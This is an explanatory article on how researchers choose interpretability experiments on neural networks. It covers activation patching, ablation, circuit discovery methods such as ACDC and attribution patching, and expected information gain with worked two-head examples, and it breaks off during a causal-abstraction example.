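# Choosing Informative Experiments on the Internals of Neural Networks

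## Experiments on a trained network and what they cost

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number it computes along the way, but the numbers are unlabeled, and reading them rarely shows what they are for. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they feed the network a chosen input, change something inside it while it runs, and measure how the output changes. One such experiment takes little computation, but even a small language model allows far more of them than any computer could run. Researchers have to choose which to run, and the statistical theory of how to choose is called experimental design. Its Bayesian branch ranks candidate experiments by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that the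 experimenter predicts from each.

### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads these vectors and adds to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads and neuron layers, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), write to this stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns weights to the positions up to that point and copies information from the ones with the most weight. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

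Every unit adds its output to one shared stream, so a later unit can use the output of any earlier one. The network can therefore be drawn as a graph, with heads and neuron layers as nodes and an edge from each unit to every later one. A component is any part of the network on which a researcher can intervene separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists neurons, layers and larger modules as examples, and calls the choice among them the granularity of the analysis. A circuit is a subgraph proposed to carry out a given behaviour.

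The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 sentences of this pattern, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads push against the correct answer. The account covers only attention. Knocking out all the neuron layers after the first also destroys the behaviour, but Wang and colleagues left the role of those layers for later work.

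### One patching experiment, step by step

Activation patching copies an activation (a component's output in a particular run) from a run on one input into a run on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs and a score, illustrated here with the Mary and John sentence.

1. Clean run: feed the model the sentence as it stands and save the output of every head. "Mary" gets the higher logit.
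2. Corrupted run: change the second "John" to "Mary", so that Mary is now the giver. The length and the grammar stay the same, but the right answer is now "John" and the model's preference flips.
3. Patched run: feed in the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the output of the one head under test with the output saved from the clean run. The later layers recompute as usual.
4. Score: take the logit difference LD, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", in all three runs and compute

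$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_\text{patched} - LD_\text{corrupted}}{LD_\text{clean} - LD_\text{corrupted}}$$

In a made-up example, LD is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted one. If patching a head brings LD to −1.4, the score is 2.1/7, or 0.3, so restoring the head recovers 30% of the lost preference. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, 1 means full recovery, and a negative score means that restoring the head moved the model further from the right answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other measures, partly because a component that raises the logits of both names equally leaves it unchanged.

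Zhang and Nanda ran this test on every head in GPT-2 Small, averaging over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. The sweep detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit had taken more targeted patching and extensive manual inspection.

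The copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see what breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that a component can appear to matter in one direction but not the other. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour (an OR gate), corrupting one in a clean run has no effect because the other still produces it, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both components (an AND gate), corrupting one in a clean run breaks it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect.

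### What to put in a component's place

Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run is one form of ablation, an intervention that removes the information a component carries. Researchers use three main replacements for the component's original activation.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. They suspected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the output's usual average as a constant offset.

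Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs. This erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. An average over Mary and John sentences would preserve the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different input, so the replacement is a value the network actually produces. A careful choice of that input controls which information the ablation removes. Swapping the giver, as above, preserves the sentence's grammar and changes only the roles of the names.

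An experiment, then, is a choice of input, of intervention (which components, and what goes in their place) and of measured outcome.

### Counting the experiments

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. The table counts the different sets of heads that could be ablated together. Every experiment uses the same replacement value, measures the same outcome, and runs on the 500 prompts from Zhang and Nanda's sweep.

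| Heads ablated together | Experiments | Runs at 500 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 72,000 |
| Two | 10,296 | 5.1 million |
| Three | 487,344 | 244 million |
| Any subset | about 2.2 × 10^43 | about 1.1 × 10^46 |

The experiments in the first row take an afternoon, while those in the last row are impossible to run in full. The first row would be enough if components acted independently, because the effect of ablating any subset would then be the sum of the single effects. The OR gate is the simplest case where they don't, since ablating either component alone has no effect but ablating both does. A researcher can't tell from the first row which of the 10,296 pairs are worth testing.

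These figures are also underestimates. A head may do different things at different words, so Wang and colleagues treated a head at a given token position as the unit, which multiplies the 144 heads by the number of tokens in the sentence. Finding out which connections matter, and not just which heads, means considering about 32,000 edges in the same small model. The table also holds the prompts fixed, although an experimenter is free to choose them.

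### Two shortcuts from 2023

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the systematic sweep. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces the signal on the edge with its value on a corrupted input, and measures how much the model's predictions change. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the divergence rises by less than a preset threshold, ACDC deletes the edge and tests the next one with that deletion in place. On a task where GPT-2 Small has to finish "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

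ACDC runs at most 32,000 tests, rather than testing all 2^32,000 possible subgraphs, because it searches greedily and never reconsiders a deletion. Conmy and colleagues report that the results depend heavily on the threshold and the metric, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. ACDC also tends to miss attention heads that make the right answer less likely.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed the same year, does without the separate experiments altogether. Write $a$ for a component's activation in the clean run, $a'$ for its activation in the corrupted run and $M$ for the measured outcome, say the logit difference. The estimated effect of swapping one for the other is

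$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the outcome changes when the activation moves a little, and the formula multiplies that rate by the distance the activation would actually move. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, yields the gradients for all components at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair scored every edge in the graph, and they kept the top-scoring ones as the circuit. (They describe ACDC's cost as exponential in the number of nodes. That looks like a slip, since the published algorithm tests each edge once.)

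Attribution patching is inaccurate where effects are nonlinear, because it uses a linear approximation. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a loose match between the estimates and the exact measurements, with an R² of 0.27. The estimates were roughly twice the true effect. Even so, the method recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which surprised them. They advised running attribution patching first, then ACDC on whatever remained.

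### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Gradient estimates have largely replaced direct patching. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes direct patching as the earlier approach to circuit localisation and scalable attribution-based approximations as the recent one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in *MIB* to compare the methods. The best on average was a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs (five in their tests). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same method but replaces the gradient with a different rule, RelP.

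Exact patching of every edge was feasible only on the two smallest of the benchmark's four language models, and its results there were mixed. On the indirect-object task, it was the best method in GPT-2 Small, but in Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49 on an error measure where 0 is perfect and a random circuit scores 0.72, while the averaged-gradient method scored 0.02. This may be partly because exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. They also point out that it removes one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. If so, measuring the effects of single edges more exactly will not make up for the lack of measurements on combinations of edges.

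For large models, researchers now usually screen every component with gradients and intervene directly only on a short list. Zhang and Wang (2026) describe this procedure in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They traced most of the error in the gradient estimates to nonlinearity in later layers, and added a second-order correction for components whose estimates look unreliable. The correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The averaged-gradient alternative they tested would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size.

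Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, come closest to treating the choice of experiment as a problem in its own right. They allow 256 exact measurements per layer and ask which components to measure. Large estimated effects do not necessarily have large errors, so they use some of the measurements on a representative sample and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They use the rest on the components with the largest estimated effects. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with measuring only the components with the largest estimated effects, at the same running time.

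ACDC is also still in use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used it to extract 75 circuits from five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with three independent extractions for each condition. Repeated extractions under the same condition gave different sets of edges, but the resulting circuits did the same computation.

A run of ACDC returns one subgraph, without recording which deletions were close calls or which other subgraphs would have served as well. Attribution patching returns a number for every edge, but the number estimates the size of the edge's effect, not the probability that the edge belongs to the mechanism. Zhang, Zheng and Wang do model uncertainty, but only about the size of each component's effect. None of these methods assigns probabilities to rival accounts of the mechanism, so none can be used to choose the next experiment by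 how well it would distinguish between them.

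## Expected information gain, defined and computed

A researcher can choose among experiments by computing the expected information gain (EIG) of each, a number that measures how well the experiment would separate rival accounts of a mechanism. The calculation requires a list of the accounts, a probability for each, and a prediction of what the experiment would show if each were true. Lindley introduced the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He based it on Claude Shannon's information theory and intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

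### Prior, likelihood, posterior and entropy

Write $h$ for a hypothesis, $e$ for an experiment and $y$ for its outcome. The prior $p(h)$ is the probability a researcher gives to $h$ before the experiment. The likelihood $p(y \mid h, e)$ is the probability of seeing $y$ if $h$ is true and the researcher runs $e$. Once the outcome is in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

$$p(h \mid y, e) = \frac{p(h)\,p(y \mid h, e)}{p(y \mid e)}, \qquad p(y \mid e) = \sum_h p(h)\,p(y \mid h, e)$$

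The denominator is the overall probability of the outcome, averaged over the hypotheses.

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If one option has all the probability, the entropy is 0. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and each doubling adds another bit. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are uneven, so a 90/10 split between two options has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

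### Two formulas for one quantity

EIG is the entropy over the hypotheses now, minus the entropy the researcher expects to be left with afterwards. The outcome is still unknown, so the second term is an average over possible outcomes:

$$\text{EIG}(e) = H[p(h)] - \sum_y p(y \mid e)\, H[p(h \mid y, e)]$$

Call this the hypothesis form. An equivalent formula uses only entropies of the outcome, and it takes three steps to get there.

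1. Write out both entropies and collect them into one sum over pairs of hypothesis and outcome. This works because averaging the posterior over all outcomes gives back the prior.

$$\text{EIG}(e) = \sum_{h,y} p(h)\,p(y \mid h, e)\, \log_2 \frac{p(h \mid y, e)}{p(h)}$$

2. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives $p(h \mid y, e)/p(h) = p(y \mid h, e)/p(y \mid e)$. Put the right-hand ratio inside the logarithm.

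3. Split the logarithm of the ratio into a difference and sum each part separately.

$$\text{EIG}(e) = H[p(y \mid e)] - \sum_h p(h)\, H[p(y \mid h, e)]$$

We call this the outcome form. It is the total uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew the mechanism. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) gives a similar derivation for continuous unknowns, with integrals in place of sums.

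The outcome form takes much less computation because it requires only the current probabilities. The hypothesis form requires 20,880 separate posteriors for the 10,440 ways to ablate one or two heads in GPT-2 Small, with two possible outcomes each. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made this point for active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled. They named the criterion BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is high when each hypothesis gives a confident prediction but the predictions differ, so that the overall prediction is uncertain. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) traces the same quantity through several literatures, where it is also called mutual information and query by committee.

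### Two heads and four hypotheses

Suppose a researcher has traced a behaviour to two attention heads, A and B, and considers four accounts of how they produce it. The researcher can ablate A, B or both, and records only whether the behaviour breaks.

| Hypothesis | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone carries the behaviour | breaks | survives | breaks |
| B alone carries the behaviour | survives | breaks | breaks |
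| Either head suffices | survives | survives | breaks |
| Both heads are needed | breaks | breaks | breaks |

With equal priors of 0.25 and no noise, the entropy over the four hypotheses is 2 bits. Ablating A leaves two equally likely hypotheses whatever the result, which reduces the entropy to 1 bit, so the expected information gain is 1 bit. The outcome form gives the same answer. The outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty because the behaviour breaks with probability 0.5, and knowing the hypothesis would remove all of it. Ablating B also has an expected gain of 1 bit, and the two single ablations together identify the mechanism.

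Ablating both heads is worth nothing. The behaviour breaks under all four hypotheses, so the researcher learns nothing by watching it break.

Now suppose that each reading has a 10% chance of being wrong. The outcome of ablating A still has an entropy of 1 bit, but 0.469 bits would remain even if the researcher knew which hypothesis was true, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Computing the gain from the entropy over hypotheses gives the same result. If the researcher sees the behaviour break, the posterior is 0.45 each for "A alone" and "both needed" and 0.05 each for the other two. That distribution has an entropy of 1.469 bits, which is 0.531 below the original 2.

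When the priors are unequal, the single ablations can differ in expected information gain. Suppose there is again no noise and the hypotheses, in the order of the table, have priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Ablating A breaks the behaviour with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so its expected gain is still 1 bit. Ablating B breaks it with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so its expected gain is the entropy of a 40/60 split, 0.971 bits.

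| Expected information gain, in bits | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors, no noise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal priors, 10% wrong readings | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Priors 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, no noise | 1 | 0.971 | 0 |

The difference between 1 and 0.971 bits matters only if the researcher can run just one experiment. Running both single ablations, in either order, gains 1.846 bits, which is all of the prior entropy. More generally, the review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that the expected gains of successive experiments add up to the expected gain of the whole sequence, provided that the researcher recomputes the probabilities after each result.

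These numbers don't account for a possible third head that takes over when A is removed, because no hypothesis in the table includes one.

### Noise in a deterministic network

A 10% error rate makes sense here because the probabilities in EIG describe what the researcher can predict. A trained network, run twice on the same sentence with the same ablation, gives the same logits apart from rounding, but Rainforth and colleagues point out that the outcome counts as random before the experiment even if the process behind it is not. For a network, the unpredictability has several sources.

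Sampled inputs are the most obvious source of variation. A hypothesis about the indirect-object task covers a whole population of sentences, but the researcher tests it on only some of them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small gets about one sentence in 140 wrong even without an ablation. Resample ablation adds more variation because it takes the replacement activation from another sampled input.

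A threshold can also produce wrong readings. "Breaks" might mean that the logit difference falls below half its usual value. If ablating a head reduces the logit difference to 52% of that value on one batch of prompts and 48% on the next, the recorded outcome flips even though the network's behavior has hardly changed.

Coarse hypotheses are harder to deal with. "A alone carries the behaviour" doesn't specify whether ablating A should remove 60% of the logit difference or 95%, so the likelihood has to spread probability over a range of effect sizes. Running more prompts reduces the sampling error but doesn't narrow this range.

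The value of a second reading also depends on whether its error is independent of the first reading's error. With 10% independent errors and equal priors, a first reading of A's ablation provides 0.531 bits and a second adds only 0.211, while moving on to B would add another 0.531. If the second reading uses the same prompts as the first, it adds nothing. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) calls this persistent noise, meaning that repeating a query always gives the same answer, right or wrong. In a deterministic network, researchers can average errors away only by changing something, usually the prompts.

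### Information, effect size, variance and value

The sweeps with ACDC and attribution patching rank components or connections by effect size. In the two-head example, ablating both heads has the largest and most certain effect of the three experiments but the lowest EIG.

Expected effect and expected information gain can also differ for single ablations. Suppose the researcher is fairly sure that A alone carries the behaviour, with a prior of 0.85, and gives each of the other three hypotheses 0.05. Ablating A now breaks the behaviour with probability 0.9 and ablating B with probability 0.1. The expected effect of ablating A is nine times as large, yet both experiments have the same expected information gain, 0.469 bits, because a 90/10 split is as uncertain as a 10/90 split. Most of the value of ablating A comes from the small chance that the behaviour survives. That result would leave the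 researcher less certain than before, with "B alone" and "either suffices" equally likely, and would raise the entropy from 0.848 bits to 1. This is possible because only the average entropy over outcomes is guaranteed not to rise.

Outcome variance is more closely related to EIG. *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022) describes a common rule, due to David MacKay, of querying wherever the prediction is most uncertain. This amounts to using the outcome form without its second term, which is harmless if the noise is the same for every experiment but can otherwise select uninformative experiments. For example, if the unablated model gives the two names equal probability on a batch of sentences, and the two results of any ablation are equally likely under all four hypotheses, the outcome has the maximum entropy of 1 bit but the experiment's EIG is 0. Houlsby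 and colleagues discuss this failure in classifiers, where selection by outcome entropy repeatedly picks points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions.

The experiment with the highest EIG is also not always the most useful one for a decision. For example, a researcher with the earlier priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 may only need to decide whether to delete head B from the model. Deleting it is safe if A alone carries the behaviour or either head suffices, which has probability 0.6. The researcher would make the right choice with probability 0.7 after ablating A and with certainty after ablating B. Ablating A still has the higher EIG (1 bit versus 0.971 bits), because EIG counts every distinction between hypotheses equally.

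The remedy is to compute information about the question that matters. Rainforth and colleagues stress that a researcher can define EIG for almost any quantity, including ones that are not parameters of the model. For the yes-or-no question "is it safe to delete B?", ablating B has an EIG of 0.971 bits and ablating A only 0.125. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), among others, uses the same observation to design experiments for a particular use. Changing the question has a drawback, though, when a researcher picks experiments one after another.

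### Greedy and planned selection

Greedy selection runs the experiment with the highest EIG, updates the probabilities and repeats. Planned selection searches for the best policy, a rule that specifies the next experiment for every possible series of results so far. Planning is better in principle, but it quickly requires too much computation to be practical.

The two-head example shows how greedy selection can fail. Let the priors be equal again, and suppose the researcher only wants to know whether one head does the job alone or the two heads are jointly involved (either suffices, or both are needed). If ablating A breaks the behaviour, "A alone" and "both needed" remain equally likely, so the answer is still 50/50. It is also 50/50 if the behaviour survives, and the same holds for ablating B. All three experiments therefore have an expected information gain of 0 bits about this question,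 and a greedy researcher would choose any experiment with a gain of 0.01 bits instead. Yet the two single ablations together settle the question, because different results mean that one head works alone and matching results mean that the heads are jointly involved.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, attribute such failures to complementarity between tests. With $n$ hypotheses sorted into classes, they give cases where greedily maximizing information gain about the class has a testing cost on the order of $n/\log n$ times that of the best policy. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) also reports that a greedy policy can perform arbitrarily badly when tests complement each other.

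Measuring information about all four hypotheses would solve the two-head researcher's problem, but this approach does not always work. Golovin and colleagues describe $n$ equally likely hypotheses and $n$ tests, where each test comes out positive under only one hypothesis, and a researcher who only wants to know whether the last hypothesis is true. The last test alone would answer that question. But all the tests have the same expected information gain about the full list of hypotheses, so a greedy researcher may run about $n/2$ of them on average before running the last one.

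Their own algorithm, EC², avoids both traps. It links every pair of hypotheses that imply different answers to the question, weights each link by the product of their probabilities, and picks the test expected to cut the most weight. A test cuts a link when its outcome rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. In the two-head case there are four equal links, and ablating A cuts three of them whatever the result, so EC² scores this experiment highly, while greedy information gain scores it at zero. Golovin and colleagues tried a fast approximation of EC² on experiments meant to tell apart four economic theories of how people choose under risk, and it typically did better than information gain and the other standard criteria.

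Greedy selection has a guarantee when the problem is adaptive submodular. Golovin and Krause introduced this property, which means that the expected benefit of any experiment never grows as results come in. The question about joint involvement violates it, since ablating B is worth nothing at first and one bit once the researcher has ablated A. When there is no noise and the goal is to identify the exact hypothesis, the prior probability that an experiment rules out is adaptive submodular. For experiments with two outcomes, choosing by ruled-out probability and choosing by EIG both pick the experiment with the most even split.

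Greedy selection costs at most $4(1 + \ln Q)$ times as much as the best policy, where $Q$ is the total benefit to be collected, in whole units. This bound comes from *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022). Two earlier bounds were wrong. Golovin and Krause first claimed a factor of $1 + \ln Q$, but other researchers found an error in the proof, and the corrected version gave the square of that factor. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) refuted both using a problem with four items and $Q = 1$. Either bound would make greedy selection optimal there, but it costs 1.15 times the optimum. A computer search found another problem with a ratio of 1.3.

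This guarantee is weak in practice. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, $Q$ is 999 and the factor is about 32, so if the best policy needs 10 experiments, greedy selection could take more than 300 and still satisfy the bound. Golovin and colleagues note that finding a policy with a better than logarithmic factor is NP-hard, so a practical algorithm is unlikely to have a much better guarantee. Choosing a whole batch of experiments in advance has a similar limit. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best achievable result.

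When outcomes are noisy, the guarantee for greedy information gain depends on the noise. In *Sequential Information Maximization*, Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) proved bounds that require separability, which roughly means that different true outcomes can still be told apart despite the noise. When separability is too low, the greedy policy fails to select informative tests.

Some methods plan ahead. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) computes a whole sequence of measurements, so it can make trade-offs between steps that greedy selection can't. It maximises the entropy of the outcomes, which equals EIG only if the hypothesis determines the outcome. Deep adaptive design trains a neural network on simulated experiments beforehand. The network then takes the results so far and returns the next design almost instantly.

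Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks chose better experiments than greedy methods did, and mention planning as one reason. But Klein, Neiswanger and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Simulation-Based Inference for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, found that greedy methods had mainly suffered from getting stuck in local optima while searching for the design with the highest EIG. When they started from many candidate designs at once, improved each by gradient ascent and kept the best, greedy selection matched or beat the existing methods on standard benchmarks, by up to 22%. Planning ahead may therefore matter less than the earlier comparisons suggested. Local optima are not a problem for a researcher who can score every ablation on a finite list.

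### Estimating it

EIG is easy to compute for a short list of hypotheses and a yes-or-no outcome. With 1,000 hypotheses and the 10,440 single and double ablations in GPT-2 Small, the outcome form has about 21 million terms, which a laptop can add up in seconds. The hard part is writing down the likelihoods. If there are too many hypotheses to list, the researcher can sample them from the prior and still go through the possible outcomes one by one.

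The trouble starts when the outcome is a continuous number, such as the logit difference itself. The researcher then has to simulate outcomes. The standard procedure draws $N$ hypotheses from the prior, simulates an outcome $y_n$ from each hypothesis $h_n$, and computes

$$\widehat{\text{EIG}}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p(y_n \mid h_n, e)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid h'_m, e)}$$

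The denominator estimates the overall probability of $y_n$, using $M$ further hypotheses $h'_m$ from the prior. Every simulated outcome needs its own inner average, so each experiment requires $N \times M$ likelihood evaluations. Based on the convergence rates that Rainforth and colleagues give, making the error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times the computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

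The estimate is also too high on average, because taking the logarithm of a noisy average biases it. Adding $h_n$ to the hypotheses in the denominator makes it too low on average instead, so the averages of the two versions bracket the true value. A more elaborate scheme combines estimates with different values of $M$ so that the bias cancels exactly, and recovers the ordinary rate of convergence.

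Variational methods avoid the inner average by learning an approximation once and reusing it. One can fit a distribution $q(y \mid e)$ to simulated outcomes and put it in the denominator, which gives an upper bound on EIG, or fit an approximate posterior $q(h \mid y, e)$ and use it in the hypothesis form, which gives a lower bound. Either way, the amounts of computation needed for fitting and averaging add instead of multiplying.

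All this assumes that the researcher can evaluate the likelihood. Sometimes a hypothesis exists only as a simulator, a program that produces outcomes without giving their probabilities. An example would be a proposed circuit that someone can run but not analyse. Simulation-based inference handles such cases by training neural networks on simulated data. Klein and colleagues showed that each of its three main varieties learns a quantity used in some formula for EIG: the likelihood, the posterior, or the ratio of the likelihood to the overall probability of the outcome. Their new estimator learns both the likelihood and the overall probability and takes the ratio. Errors in the two learned densities push the result in opposite directions, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on EIG.

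Klein and colleagues assume differentiable simulators and minutes to hours between measurements, as in astronomy. But the choice of which heads to ablate is discrete, and Rainforth and colleagues list discrete designs among the cases that gradient-based methods still handle poorly. Ablations are also quick to run. Ablating one head on 500 prompts in a small model takes a minute or two at most, so a selection procedure that needs an hour of computing per step is worth running only if each step saves dozens of ablations.

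Cheaper bounds exist for some problems. If the outcome is a linear function of unknown quantities plus noise, and everything is Gaussian, EIG has an exact formula. For a single measurement, it is

$$\text{EIG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the predicted outcome across the researcher's uncertainty and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Again the size of the effect doesn't enter. An ablation that lowers the logit difference by 3 whatever the unknown quantities turn out to be has $s^2 = 0$ and is worth nothing. Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm (2026), in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design*, extend this signal-to-noise form to nonlinear problems as guaranteed bounds on EIG, without nested sampling. Their bounds use covariances and Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the outcome depends on the parameters. That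 suits a researcher who is estimating effect sizes better than one who is choosing from a list of circuits.

### Other measures of information

EIG is one of the candidate measures of how informative an experiment is. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observed that statisticians did not generally agree on what counts as a valid measure, and proposed minimum requirements for one. EIG is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior, and the main recent objection to it concerns that divergence.

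KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, which become extreme where one of the probabilities is close to zero. Wu, Liang and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, demonstrated this with a standard bell curve and a copy of it in which 1% of the probability sat far out in the tail. When they estimated the divergence from samples of both, the estimate rose almost linearly with the number of rare points in the sample, so it varied a great deal from trial to trial. They argue that better estimators of EIG can't fix this, because the ratio is part of EIG itself.

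Wu and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the average over outcomes but replaces the divergence with a distance between prior and posterior that involves no ratios. One option is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Another is maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth test functions under the two distributions. For the common bounded versions of maximum mean discrepancy, they proved that a small error in the prior or the likelihood can change an experiment's score only by a limited amount. Proving this for the Wasserstein distance required further assumptions about the tails of the prior and the smoothness of the model.

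That kind of stability would be useful in research on circuits, where priors are mostly guesswork. But when the hypotheses form a short list with explicit probabilities, the researcher can compute the divergence exactly, which avoids the sampling problem. Zero probabilities can still cause errors. In the noiseless version of the two-head example, one misread outcome gives the true hypothesis a probability of 0, and no later result can raise it. Allowing for a 10% error rate prevents this without changing the measure.

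The Wasserstein distance also requires a distance between hypotheses, which EIG does not. If every pair of hypotheses is 1 apart, with the unequal priors and no noise, ablating A scores 0.5 and ablating B scores 0.48, the same order as before. A researcher could instead use the number of edges by which two circuits differ as the distance, which would favour experiments that separate very different circuits over those that separate near-duplicates. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different sets of edges did the same computation, so a distance based on edges could give a high score to an experiment that separates two descriptions of one mechanism.

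## Which hypotheses about a mechanism an experiment can separate

Expected information gain is always relative to a particular list of hypotheses. The list was easy to write for the two-head example because there were only two heads and one thing to record. For a real network, researchers first have to decide what kind of statement belongs on the list, and that decision limits what they can learn from any experiment.

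### Effects, circuits and algorithms

A researcher might hypothesize an effect size, for example that ablating a certain head lowers the logit difference by 1.2 on average over Mary and John sentences. This hypothesis predicts the result of that ablation, within sampling error, but of no other ablation unless the researcher also assumes that effects add up. Effect sizes are easy to settle, though, because running the ablation on every prompt of interest measures the effect exactly.

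A hypothesis about circuit membership names a set of components or edges and predicts that the behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything outside the set. Researchers often also expect the behaviour to break when they ablate a member of the set, but this second prediction can fail when the first holds. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce the behaviour. Then A passes the first test on its own, but ablating A doesn't break the behaviour because B still produces it. Whether A is in the circuit therefore depends on which test the researcher uses to define membership. Under either definition, a circuit specifies only where the components are, not what they compute.

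A hypothesis about an algorithm specifies the intermediate variables in a computation, how each depends on the others, and which activations represent each one. This type of hypothesis makes the most specific predictions because it gives the exact output that should result when the researcher changes one variable and leaves the rest alone.

### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher writes the hypothesized algorithm as a small graph of variables, then defines an alignment, which gives each variable its own group of activations and a rule for reading the variable's value from them. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm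 always has the same result as changing the matching activations in the network.

The usual test is the interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task on two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", and checks whether they agree. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement this algorithm, with four neurons for each variable.

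1. Base input: triangle, triangle, square, square. Both pairs match, so the answer is True.
2. Source input: triangle, square, square, pentagon. Neither pair matches, so the answer is again True.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the four neurons for "first pair equal" with their values from the source run.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. "First pair equal" is now False and "second pair equal" is still True, so the algorithm outputs False. The network should do the same.

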